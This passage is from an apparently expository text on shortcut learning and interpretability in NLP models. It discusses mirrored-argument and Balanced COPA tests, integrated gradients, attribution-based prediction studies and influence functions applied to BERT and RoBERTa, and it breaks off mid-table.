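A more direct test is to change the claim and see whether the model's answer changes. Each item contains a warrant for the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao copied every item, negated the claim and swapped the correct answer. In the mirrored Google item, the reason and the two warrants are the same, but the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly" and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. For most claims in the validation and test sets, the negated version already occurred elsewhere in the dataset, and a native speaker wrote the rest. The SemEval organizers had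 suggested this remedy a year earlier.

Mirroring the ten invented items produces 20. In 12 of them, "not" occurs in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant is correct in 6, so the productivity of "not" is exactly 0.5. Every other cue in the warrants also has a productivity of 0.5. As with the paired multiple-choice questions, a model that ignores the claim gets only one item of each pair right. This is also true of a model that picks the more believable warrant or guesses the claim from the reason. The investigator only has to suspect that a model might be ignoring the claim, and doesn't have to know what it uses instead.

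BERT's best run scored 53.3% on the mirrored set, and the median across runs was 50.5%. Niven and Kao later found a bug in how their code set the random seeds, so they repeated the experiment and got similar results. The best run in the repeat scored 77.5% on the original test set and 53.9% on the mirrored one.

A score of 50% on mirrored items can be the average of very different scores on the original items and their mirror images. If a typical run still scored 71% on the originals, it must have scored only about 30% on the mirror images.

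### Did BERT learn nothing?

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". BERT's results on the mirrored set show that its choice of warrant hardly depended on the claim in any useful way. But two explanations for this are compatible with BERT having some ability to comprehend arguments.

BERT may have trouble with negation. A model that understood arguments but overlooked the "not" in a claim would treat "Google is a harmful monopoly" and "Google is not a harmful monopoly" as the same sentence, choose the same warrant for both, and score 50%. In 2017, Habernal and colleagues added items with opposite claims to the training data of simpler neural networks. The networks stayed at chance on the original test set, and the researchers suspected that the networks could not distinguish a claim from its negation. The mirrored set can't separate this weakness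 from a failure to follow arguments, because it changes only the claim, usually by negating it. Opposite claims worded without a negation, such as "Google leaves its rivals a fair chance", would make a better comparison.

BERT's failure on the mirrored test could also be due to its training data. A correction to the paper explains that BERT trained only on items with their original claims, even for this test. The warrants alone were often enough to find the answer in those items, so training did little to teach BERT to use the claim. The failure therefore shows what BERT learned from this data more than what it could learn from better data.

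Niven and Kao mention in a footnote that BERT does beat chance if it also trains on negated claims, but they attribute this to cues that combine the claim with the warrants. In the Google item, for example, a model could choose the warrant with "not" when the claim contains "not", and the warrant without it otherwise. This rule gets both the original and its mirror image right without any understanding of monopolies. Training on the original claims alone makes such rules less useful on the test, where the combinations are distributed differently. But it also means BERT doesn't see the balanced examples from which it might have learned the task.

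The evidence therefore indicates only that BERT's 77% accuracy came mostly, and perhaps entirely, from something other than connecting reasons to claims. It does not establish whether BERT was able to connect them.

### Balanced COPA

Another mirrored dataset avoids both problems because it changes more than a "not" and includes the mirrored items in the training data. COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests whether a model can recognize causes and effects. In one item, the model must choose whether "The woman hummed to herself" because she was in a good mood or because she was nervous.

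Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, trained RoBERTa on the options alone, and it scored 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The cue with the highest coverage was the word "a". It appears in only one of the options in 21.2% of training items, and that option is correct in 57.5% of those items. By the formula above, using this cue alone would raise accuracy to only 51.6%, so here too the model must have combined many weak cues.

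To balance the data, five people wrote a mirrored version of each of the 500 training items, with a new premise that made the wrong option the right one. "The woman trembled", for instance, makes nervousness the better explanation. On 100 items of each kind, the majority answer of three crowd workers was correct for all the original items and 97% of the mirrored ones. The workers agreed with each other less on the mirrored items, some of which depend on a small detail. For example, someone who receives "someone's package" rather than "a package" will probably take it to the post office.

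Kavumba and colleagues tested the models on COPA's ordinary test set, which they divided into 190 Easy items and 310 Hard ones. The Easy items were those that RoBERTa had solved from the options alone in all three of its runs.

| Model | Training data | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
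| RoBERTa | Balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Balanced training removed BERT's 12-point advantage on Easy items and lowered its overall score only slightly. The balanced set is twice as large as the original, which might have helped, but BERT still scored 74.3% when trained on only half of it, with a 4-point advantage on Easy items. BERT evidently used cues when they were available, and could do much of the task without them. The paper concludes that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on cues, but RoBERTa's 6-point advantage on Easy items also disappeared with balanced training, so it probably used them a little.

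They also used feature attribution to measure how sensitive the models were to each word. After balanced training, BERT was less sensitive to a few of the most predictive words. Its sensitivity dropped most for "woman". When that word appeared in only one of an item's options, that option had been wrong three quarters of the time. BERT showed no clear pattern for most other cues, and RoBERTa showed none at all.

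Kavumba and colleagues suggest that BERT did well on COPA but not on the argument task because COPA is easier and its mirrored items don't rely on negation. The two studies also used mirrored items differently, which Kavumba and colleagues do not discuss. Niven and Kao trained BERT on unbalanced data and tested it on mirrored items, while Kavumba and colleagues trained it on mirrored items and tested it on ordinary ones. Training therefore rewarded BERT for using the premise in COPA, but not for using the claim in the argument task.

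### Later scores on the mirrored arguments

Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, rebuilt six of the competition's systems and ran them on the mirrored data. GIST, the winner, fell from 71.4% to 50.0%, the score of a model that ignores the claim. Only an earlier entry by Niven and Kao, which had first been trained on MultiNLI, stayed clearly above chance, at 55.5%.

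Language models that had seen none of the task's training items did somewhat better. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, made one text for each warrant by joining it with the reason and the claim, then checked which text a model assigned the higher probability. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, fine-tuned models on mirrored items and report averages over five runs. All scores below are for the mirrored test set.

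| Model | Training on the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 51.7% |
| XLNet-large | None | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | None | 59.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | Mirrored items | 54.0% |
| BART-large | Mirrored items | 65.5% |
| T5-large | Mirrored items | 74.3% |
| COMET (BART with added commonsense facts) | Mirrored items | 79.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | Mirrored items | 81.5% |

RoBERTa scored 59.9% on the mirrored items without training, higher than its 54.3% on the original items. Since a model can beat chance on the mirrored set only by using the claim, RoBERTa must have learned something in pretraining about which warrants go with which claims. After training on mirrored items, it did better than the average person had done on the original ones. Memorization is unlikely to explain these results, because Branco and colleagues found none of the test items in the pretraining texts they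 searched.

They still suspect a shortcut. One RoBERTa model scored 83.1% on complete items, and a version trained without the reason scored 78.5%. Without the claim, it scored exactly 50%, as it must. COMET lost only about one point without the reason. The models had therefore learned to match warrants to claims, with little help from the reason.

A model could get this result by matching the "not" in the claim to the "not" in a warrant, or by reading the two sentences sensibly. The warrant that other search engines don't redirect to Google supports the claim that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, whatever reason comes with it. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking people to answer without seeing the reason. If people also got about 80%, the models' scores would reflect how the items are written and would not indicate a shortcut.

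In another test by Branco and colleagues, a program replaced words with near-synonyms until the model's answer changed. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.6%. However, the program searches for the most damaging replacements, and such programs sometimes change the meaning or break the grammar. The drop shows that the model is fragile, but it doesn't identify a cue.

Current language models are much stronger than RoBERTa and can write missing premises themselves. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) have DeepSeek v3.2 write one to three steps that lead from a premise to a claim, and also steps that lead away from it. Other programs translate the sentences into logical formulas and check whether the claim follows. No part of this system trains on the correct answers, so it can't learn which words tend to occur in the right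 premises. But it uses an NLI model to detect contradictions, and that model may have its own shortcuts.

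## Integrated gradients on question-answering models

In most of the cases so far, investigators suspected a weakness and then changed or withheld input to test for it. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) instead began by using integrated gradients, a form of feature attribution, to compute which words of a question had produced a model's answer. They then used the results to write altered questions that the model would get wrong.

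### From the gradient to integrated gradients

A text model replaces each word with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to one of these numbers measures how fast the output changes if that number changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. The simplest form of feature attribution uses the gradient itself as the score. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the number. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, gradient times input is exactly what each input adds to the sum. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

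Neural networks are not simple sums, and the slope at a single point can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises steadily from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2, f is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Both methods therefore give the input no credit, even though changing it from 2 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This problem, called saturation, can also occur when a model gives an answer such a high probability that a small change to any word makes no difference.

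Integrated gradients avoids it by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, such as the probability of an answer, and i indexes one input number. As α goes from 0 to 1, the model's input moves from the baseline to x. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front of it is the total change in the input number. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the change is 2, so the attribution is 1.

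This equals f(2) − f(0). The attributions always sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This also provides a check on the calculation, because programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points give 0.8 in the example, and 25 give 0.96. In practice, 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%.

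The attribution depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the same input of 2 would get an attribution of 0, because f(1) and f(2) are equal. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit among inputs that work together. One example in the paper is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit and x₂ none. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A low score, or even a score of zero, therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored a word.

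Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by mathematical rules like completeness because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a model's errors from the attribution method's errors. When they applied it to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the method highlighted the name "charles" as evidence of a yes/no question. They blamed the model, but the highlight alone could not rule out a fault in the method.

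### Three models and their altered questions

Mudrakarta and colleagues studied three neural networks that predate BERT. The first answers questions about photos by choosing among 3,000 common answers, and is right 61.1% of the time. They used an empty question with the same photo as the baseline, so the attributions cover only the contribution of the question's words. They left out questions that the model answered the same way without any words.

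The model correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words in the question, including "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. When the researchers changed words with low scores, the model still answered "very", even to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building". Across the dataset, words like "there", "what", "how" and "doing" tended to score highest, while nouns often scored very low.

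To measure how few words the model needs, the researchers deleted all but the words that most often had the top score. With only the word "color" left, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% of that accuracy with no words at all, so this result mainly shows how well the model can do with the photo alone. The researchers also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually scored low, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The model repeated its answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. However, it had to choose one of its 3,000 answers even when the question no longer made sense, so it is hard to say what it should have done.

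Adding a phrase that leaves the correct answer unchanged avoids this problem. The researchers wrote three such phrases from generic words with high scores and, for comparison, three from words with low scores.

| Phrase before the question | Scores of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 61.1% |
| in not a lot of words | high | 35.5% |
| in not many words | high | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | high | 31.7% |
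| tell me | low | 51.3% |
| answer this | low | 55.7% |
| answer this for me | low | 49.8% |

Accuracy is 19% with the three high-scoring phrases and 46.9% with the three low-scoring ones, counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with all three phrases in the group. The low-scoring phrases serve as a control, since any unfamiliar opening might confuse the model. They are shorter on average, but the high-scoring "in not many words" and the low-scoring "answer this for me" both have four words, and the first lowers accuracy by 17 points more. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model uses generic words to guess what type of answer a question needs. If so, "many" may lead it to expect a number.

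The second model, Neural Programmer, answers 33.5% of questions about Wikipedia tables correctly. It chooses a sequence of operations, such as taking the largest value in a column, and attribution can explain each choice. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the model chose to take the first row, partly because of the word "gold". Its answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. Its accuracy fell to 23% on an existing test set with altered tables.

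The attributions also linked words like "not" and "same" to unrelated operations. "Not", for example, made the model more likely to take the last row or the smallest value. Adding "in not a lot of words" before the question lowered accuracy to 20.6%, and adding it after the question lowered it to 10.0%. With "please answer", whose words had low attribution scores, accuracy was 32.3% before the question and 30.7% after it. Combining four harmful phrases lowered accuracy to 3.3%, but the paper's comparison figure of 27.1% combines only two harmless ones. Accuracy with two harmful phrases was 5.6%, which is a fairer comparison.

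Some of the model's choices of operation depended on function words. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered one of the operations, and without it the model gave a wrong answer. Deleting such words from all questions reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%.

The third model answers questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown that such models often change their answer when someone adds a sentence to the passage that resembles an answer but isn't one. Mudrakarta and colleagues asked whether attribution could explain why only some of these sentences cause errors. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" didn't change the model's answer, but replacing "Bracco" with "Melfi" in the added sentence made the model answer incorrectly.

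In a sample of 1,000 questions with added sentences, the model was fooled 37% of the time if the sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 60% of the time otherwise. These figures imply that predictions based on the attributions would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting that the model would be fooled. Part of this small advantage may arise because a sentence that repeats more of the question is probably more distracting, whatever the scores of the repeated words. The study did not compare sentences that lacked low-scoring nouns.

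Mudrakarta and colleagues describe their edits as "empirical validation of attributions". The edits were necessary because the highlights alone could not have established the diagnosis. The paper states that influential inputs always receive some attribution, but the min example shows that they may receive none. The edited questions show directly that the model gives the same answer when "symmetrical" becomes "spherical". This evidence would be just as convincing if the researchers had guessed which words to change.

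Attribution did help the researchers choose what to edit. Each of the three phrases made of high-scoring words lowered the visual model's accuracy by 26 to 29 points, while those made of low-scoring words lowered it by 5 to 11. An investigator could think of deleting the question or reordering a table's rows without attribution, but would probably not have suspected that "not" makes a model read the last row. The researchers still had to recognize that "not" was irrelevant to the questions, which they could do because most people are experts at answering questions and know which words should matter.

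### Predicting behavior from attributions

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) tests whether attributions can predict how RoBERTa models that answer questions about text will respond to edited questions. If attributions were reliable enough, nobody would need to run the edited questions.

One question was whether two films were both documentaries, and the model correctly answered "yes". Integrated gradients highlighted the word "documentary" in the description of each film, which suggested that the model had compared the two. But when the researchers changed "documentary" to "romance" in one or both descriptions, the model still answered "yes" every time.

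Ye and colleagues measured how often attributions mislead in this way. They first stated a hypothesis about the model, for example that it compares the two properties. They then edited the examples and recorded whether the model's behavior matched the hypothesis. Finally, they added up the attributions of the relevant words in the original example and predicted the model's behavior from whether the total exceeded a threshold.

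They used 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts, and 276 SQuAD questions with Jia and Liang's added sentences. For the SQuAD questions, the relevant words were names and numbers, such as "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A model that uses these words should not give a wrong answer because of an added sentence about a different place or event.

| Basis for the prediction | HotpotQA yes/no questions | SQuAD with added sentences |
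|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 65.9% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 67.7% |
| Attention attribution | 66.0% | 69.4% |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0% | 70.0% |

LIME and SHAP remove parts of the input in many combinations and fit a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. Two other methods score pairs of words by applying a calculation like integrated gradients to the attention between them. Ye and colleagues devised the layer-wise version of this approach. Pairs suit question answering because a model has to match words in the question with words in the passage, and scores for single words don't show which words it matched.

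On SQuAD, the best methods were right about 70% of the time, nearly 12 points better than the model's confidence alone. Integrated gradients was right 61.6% of the time, only 3 points better than confidence and close to the 61% implied by the earlier study of a different model.

These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same examples they used to measure it. On the yes/no questions, confidence had an AUC of 0.498, no better than chance, yet its best threshold gave 64% accuracy. Fitting a threshold to 50 examples can therefore produce a 12-point advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. The possible inflation is smaller with 276 examples.

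Even the best attribution method was wrong about three in ten of the SQuAD questions, although a person had already chosen the hypothesis and the relevant words. That is accurate enough for deciding which examples to test first, but not for replacing the tests. Changing the order of the paragraphs also often changed a model's answer, probably because the model had learned where in the text answers tend to be. None of the methods tried could detect this reliance on position, because they only score words.

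*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without further assumptions about the model, some attribution scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds when an input changes. The result covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity requires that if a model merely adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

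The saturation example shows why. Both f in that example and the function g(x) = x/2 are 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 2, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 for each. But a small change to the input affects only g, so the plain gradient is 0 for f and one half for g. Integrated gradients was designed to measure the whole change from the baseline, which makes it less informative about small changes near the actual input.

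The theorem is about the worst case, and its accompanying experiments used images and tables of numbers rather than text. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that scores for trained text models do carry some information about the effects of edits. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it many times on altered inputs, which is a behavioral test.

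### Newer language models

Later models show similar weaknesses. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 well-known programming problems. When the researchers reworded a problem to change the task but kept its familiar name, the models adapted their solutions in only 54% of cases. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025), Shah, Balaji and colleagues added modifiers to questions about photos, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently performed worse. Both studies used only behavioral tests. Outside researchers cannot compute gradients for these models because the companies do not release the weights.

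*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models because of its baseline, an embedding of zeros. The path from this baseline to the actual input passes through inputs unlike anything the models saw in training, where the gradients are large and dominate the total. In one example, the method assigned so much credit to early words that it obscured the decisive one, "Columbia". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that, in general, an attribution method is faithful only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input the method uses.

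Generated text also makes it less clear what an attribution should explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model translating a sentence about a black dog into French. The model has written "Le chien est", and the next word is "noir". The French words already written help predict "noir", so they can rightly receive credit. But someone who wants to know which part of the user's request led to "noir" needs a different calculation, which attributes the word to "black".

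Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* by asking a narrower question. They find the first wrong word, or piece of a word, in a model's answer and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer, then compute which parts of the input made the model prefer the wrong one. They use AttnLRP instead of integrated gradients. AttnLRP passes credit backward through the model's layers according to fixed rules.

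Their study covers errors by small versions of the open model Qwen3 on four benchmarks. In the most common pattern, the models gave too little weight to relevant words, much as the models of 2018 did. For instance, one model had to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls".

In a test on 60 errors, masking the highest-scoring words one at a time changed the model's wrong answer after an average of 1.7 words with AttnLRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. AttnLRP thus seems to find more influential words, but the comparison does not include randomly masked words, and the new answer was not necessarily correct.

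Tan and colleagues also consider the gradient less faithful because, in the comma example, it highlights "Japan" and "Shakespearean" while AttnLRP highlights "not allowed" and "commas". They are judging faithfulness by plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. A model that broke the rule about commas may have given the rule little weight. To settle this, researchers would need a case where they already know what the model used, which is why some plant shortcuts in models.

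The method also leaves many errors unexplained. Tan and colleagues could find a suitable pair of words for only 17% to 41% of the errors on each benchmark, and even with a pair, many math errors remained unexplained. People also interpret the same attributions differently. Two annotators sorted the errors into three patterns and at first agreed on only 39% to 58% of them. After they discussed the definitions, they agreed on 83% in one benchmark.

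In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a test similar to that of Ye and colleagues, with newer models and a different procedure. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, each answered a question about a passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to a second question about the same passage, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without. The attributions came from a method that alters parts of the input and records the effect.

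| Explanation of the first answer | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most important words | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Justification that the model wrote after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Reasoning that the model wrote before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Highlighted words were practically useless in this test, but it is also harder than the earlier one, in which Ye and colleagues predicted the effect of editing the same example. This test involves different questions, and the words that mattered for one may not matter for another.

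The gains from the other explanations may not reflect knowledge of the model either. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that a language model acting as the predictor can bypass the explanation. In Hong and Roth's results, Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers.

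## Attribution applied to natural language inference models

Researchers who applied attribution to NLI models already knew from behavioral tests that negation words and word overlap were likely shortcuts. An attribution method that works should point to the same cues.

### Telltale words and integrated gradients

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, used integrated gradients to test whether BERT relies on words that go with a label. They ranked the words in MNLI's training data by local mutual information (LMI):

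LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log( p(label | word) / p(label) )

The logarithm is the PMI that Gururangan and colleagues used. Multiplying it by the frequency of the combination favors common words. Suppose again that 190 of 200 occurrences of "nobody" are in contradictions and 4,000 of 10,000 occurrences of "to" are in neutral hypotheses. "Nobody" has the higher PMI, 1.05 compared with 0.18. But the LMI of "to" is more than three times as high, because 4,000 × 0.18 is 720 and 190 × 1.05 is about 200.

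For each label, Du and colleagues took the top 5% of words, which are mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. They then computed integrated gradients for every training example and checked whether the highest-scoring words were in this group. They did the same for FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither.

| Words considered | MNLI | FEVER |
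|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| Either of the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Any of the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

The paper concludes that the models rely too much on such words, but it doesn't report how often a randomly chosen word would belong to the group. The group is only 5% of the vocabulary, but it includes some of the most common words in English, so it must cover far more than 5% of the text. The table also casts doubt on the conclusion. On MNLI, including the second-ranked word raises the share by 26.0 percentage points, so that word belonged to the group in at least 26.0% of examples. This is more often than the top-ranked word did, which is not what one would expect if these words mattered most to the model.

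The word with the highest attribution was in the hypothesis in 76% of entailment, 95% of contradiction and 96% of neutral examples in MNLI. Premises are usually longer than hypotheses, so chance can't explain these figures. But they don't show that BERT ignored the premise, because Du and colleagues computed the attributions from BERT's output for each word rather than from the input words. By that stage, BERT's layers have mixed information from both sentences into each word's output, so a high score for a word in the hypothesis may partly reflect the premise.

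One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to interpret a single highlighted word. The premise mentions an increase in national saving "to 19", and the hypothesis is "National savings are 18 now." The correct label is contradiction, but BERT predicted entailment, which the paper explains as the model using the number 18 as a shortcut. However, 18 is also the word that conflicts with the premise, so it should get a high attribution score in a competent model too.

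Du and colleagues also studied what BERT learns first. They gave each training example a two-part shortcut score. The first part is high if either of the example's top two words belongs to the label's group, and the second is high if BERT's answer and attributions after one pass through the data resemble those at the end of training. When BERT trained on the higher-scoring half of MNLI first, its accuracy on held-out examples rose quickly, then fell when training moved on to the other half. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn shortcuts first. However, the second part of the score measures early learning directly, so an example that is easy for legitimate reasons would also score high.

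They then retrained BERT to be less confident on examples with high shortcut scores. Its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.1% on MNLI's Hard examples and from 52.2% to 58.0% on HANS. As a control, they assigned the scores to examples at random. Accuracy on the Hard examples fell to 73.7%, so the real scores contained information that was useful there. But accuracy on HANS still rose to 55.3%, which means more than half of the improvement on HANS did not depend on which examples had high scores.

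Integrated gradients gave a clearer result when the researchers created the cue themselves. They put a rare quotation mark before the hypothesis in a tenth of MNLI's entailed training examples. A small version of BERT trained on this data predicted entailment for every test pair with the mark, and the mark had the highest attribution in the examples the researchers show. The cue was very strong and was a single symbol.

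### Why highlighted words cannot show overlap

Word overlap is a relation between two sentences rather than a property of any one word. In the HANS pair "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors," every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. A model that predicts "entailment" because the words match relies on all of them, so a faithful attribution method might highlight the whole hypothesis. A competent model must also use "doctors", "visited" and "lawyer" to reject entailment, so its highlights could look the same.

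Some feature attribution methods score pairs of words rather than single words, including the attention methods that Ye and colleagues tested on question answering. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends integrated gradients to pairs. Pairs suit NLI because people also explain their answers by comparing parts of the two sentences. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023), for example, an explanation for "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking" matches "two women" with "two men". But in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, a high score for the two occurrences of "lawyer" would show only that the model had matched them, which a competent model also does before it determines who visited whom.

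### Influence functions

Instance attribution instead looks for the cue in the training data. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how removing one training example would change the model's answer to a test input. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

The calculation uses the model's loss, a number that is higher the less probability the model gives to a particular answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to make the average loss on the training data small. The influence of a training example z on the answer to a test input t is

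influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which describes how that loss changes with each parameter. Giving the example slightly more weight in training would move the parameters so as to reduce this loss.
2. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated movement small where the loss curves sharply, because the other training examples resist a change there.
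3. ∇L(t) is the gradient of the loss on the test input, taking the model's own answer as the correct one. Multiplying by it converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the model's confidence in that answer.

A positive result means the training example supports the answer, so removing it should make the model less confident. A negative result means the example opposes the answer.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the parameter is a guess at a typical value, the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error. The best guess is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10, or −6, and the curvature is 1. This example is one fifth of the data, so the estimated drop from removing it is 6/5, or 1.2. Retraining on the other four numbers gives 2.5, a drop of 1.5. The estimate is too small because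 it extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's weight to its complete removal, but the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

Neural networks cause further errors because the mathematics guarantees a good estimate only if the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. BERT's loss has a more complicated shape, and developers usually stop training early. Researchers add a small constant to the Hessian to make the calculation possible, but then have to check whether the results are still useful.

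### A removal check and a comparison with highlights

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, ran this check on BERT for NLI and for sentiment analysis, where the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Computing the influence of 10,000 training examples on a single test input took about ten minutes on one graphics card, so they used only that many training examples for each task and fine-tuned only the last four of BERT's twelve layers. For NLI, they merged neutral and contradiction into one label and used 30 test examples from HANS, one for each template.

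For each test input, they removed a tenth of the training examples, retrained BERT and measured its confidence in its original answer. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most opposed | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
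| Random | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The supportive examples clearly mattered more than random ones. But the check tested groups of 1,000 examples, while an investigator usually reads only the top few. The labels may also explain part of the drop. In the NLI case that Han and colleagues show, all the supportive examples have the same label as the model's answer. Removing 1,000 examples labeled "entailment" would make a model less likely to answer "entailment", whatever else those examples had in common. Removing 1,000 random examples with the same label would have been a stricter comparison.

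Han and colleagues next compared the influence of training examples with the words that gradient times input highlighted. In sentiment analysis, training examples that contained the test input's most supportive word tended to have more influence on the answer. In NLI, such examples tended to have less. They then deleted one word from the test input, recomputed the influences and counted how many of the ten most influential examples stayed the same.

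| Word deleted from the test input | Examples unchanged, sentiment | Examples unchanged, NLI |
|---|---|---|
| The word that most supports the answer | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| The word with the median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| The word that most opposes the answer | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The paper predicted that the word most supportive of the answer would matter most, as it had in sentiment analysis. In NLI, the word most opposed to the answer mattered more, and the paper concludes that the two methods disagree on this task. The disagreement is only partial, since deleting either extreme word changed the list far more than deleting the median one. The highlights apparently identified words that mattered but did not reliably show whether those words supported the answer. The comparison can't show which method is at fault.

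### Overlap among the influential examples

The influential examples pointed to word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which highlights could not reveal. For the HANS pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", BERT correctly answered "entailment". One of the training examples that most supported this prediction has "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Both are unrelated in topic to the HANS pair, but each has a premise and hypothesis that share words. The training examples that most opposed the prediction also have high overlap.

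To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues calculated what share of the hypothesis's words each training example repeats from its premise. For each test input, they then fitted a curve to these shares:

overlap = a + b × influence + c × influence²

A positive c, the coefficient on the squared influence term, means that overlap is higher among both the most supportive and the most opposed examples than among those with little influence. Influence is measured in standard deviations from the mean. With a c of 0.0033, the squared term therefore adds about 8 percentage points of overlap at five standard deviations (0.0033 × 25).

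| Test examples | Average c, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| HANS, model answered "entailment" | 3.28 |
| HANS, model answered "non-entailment" | 3.30 |
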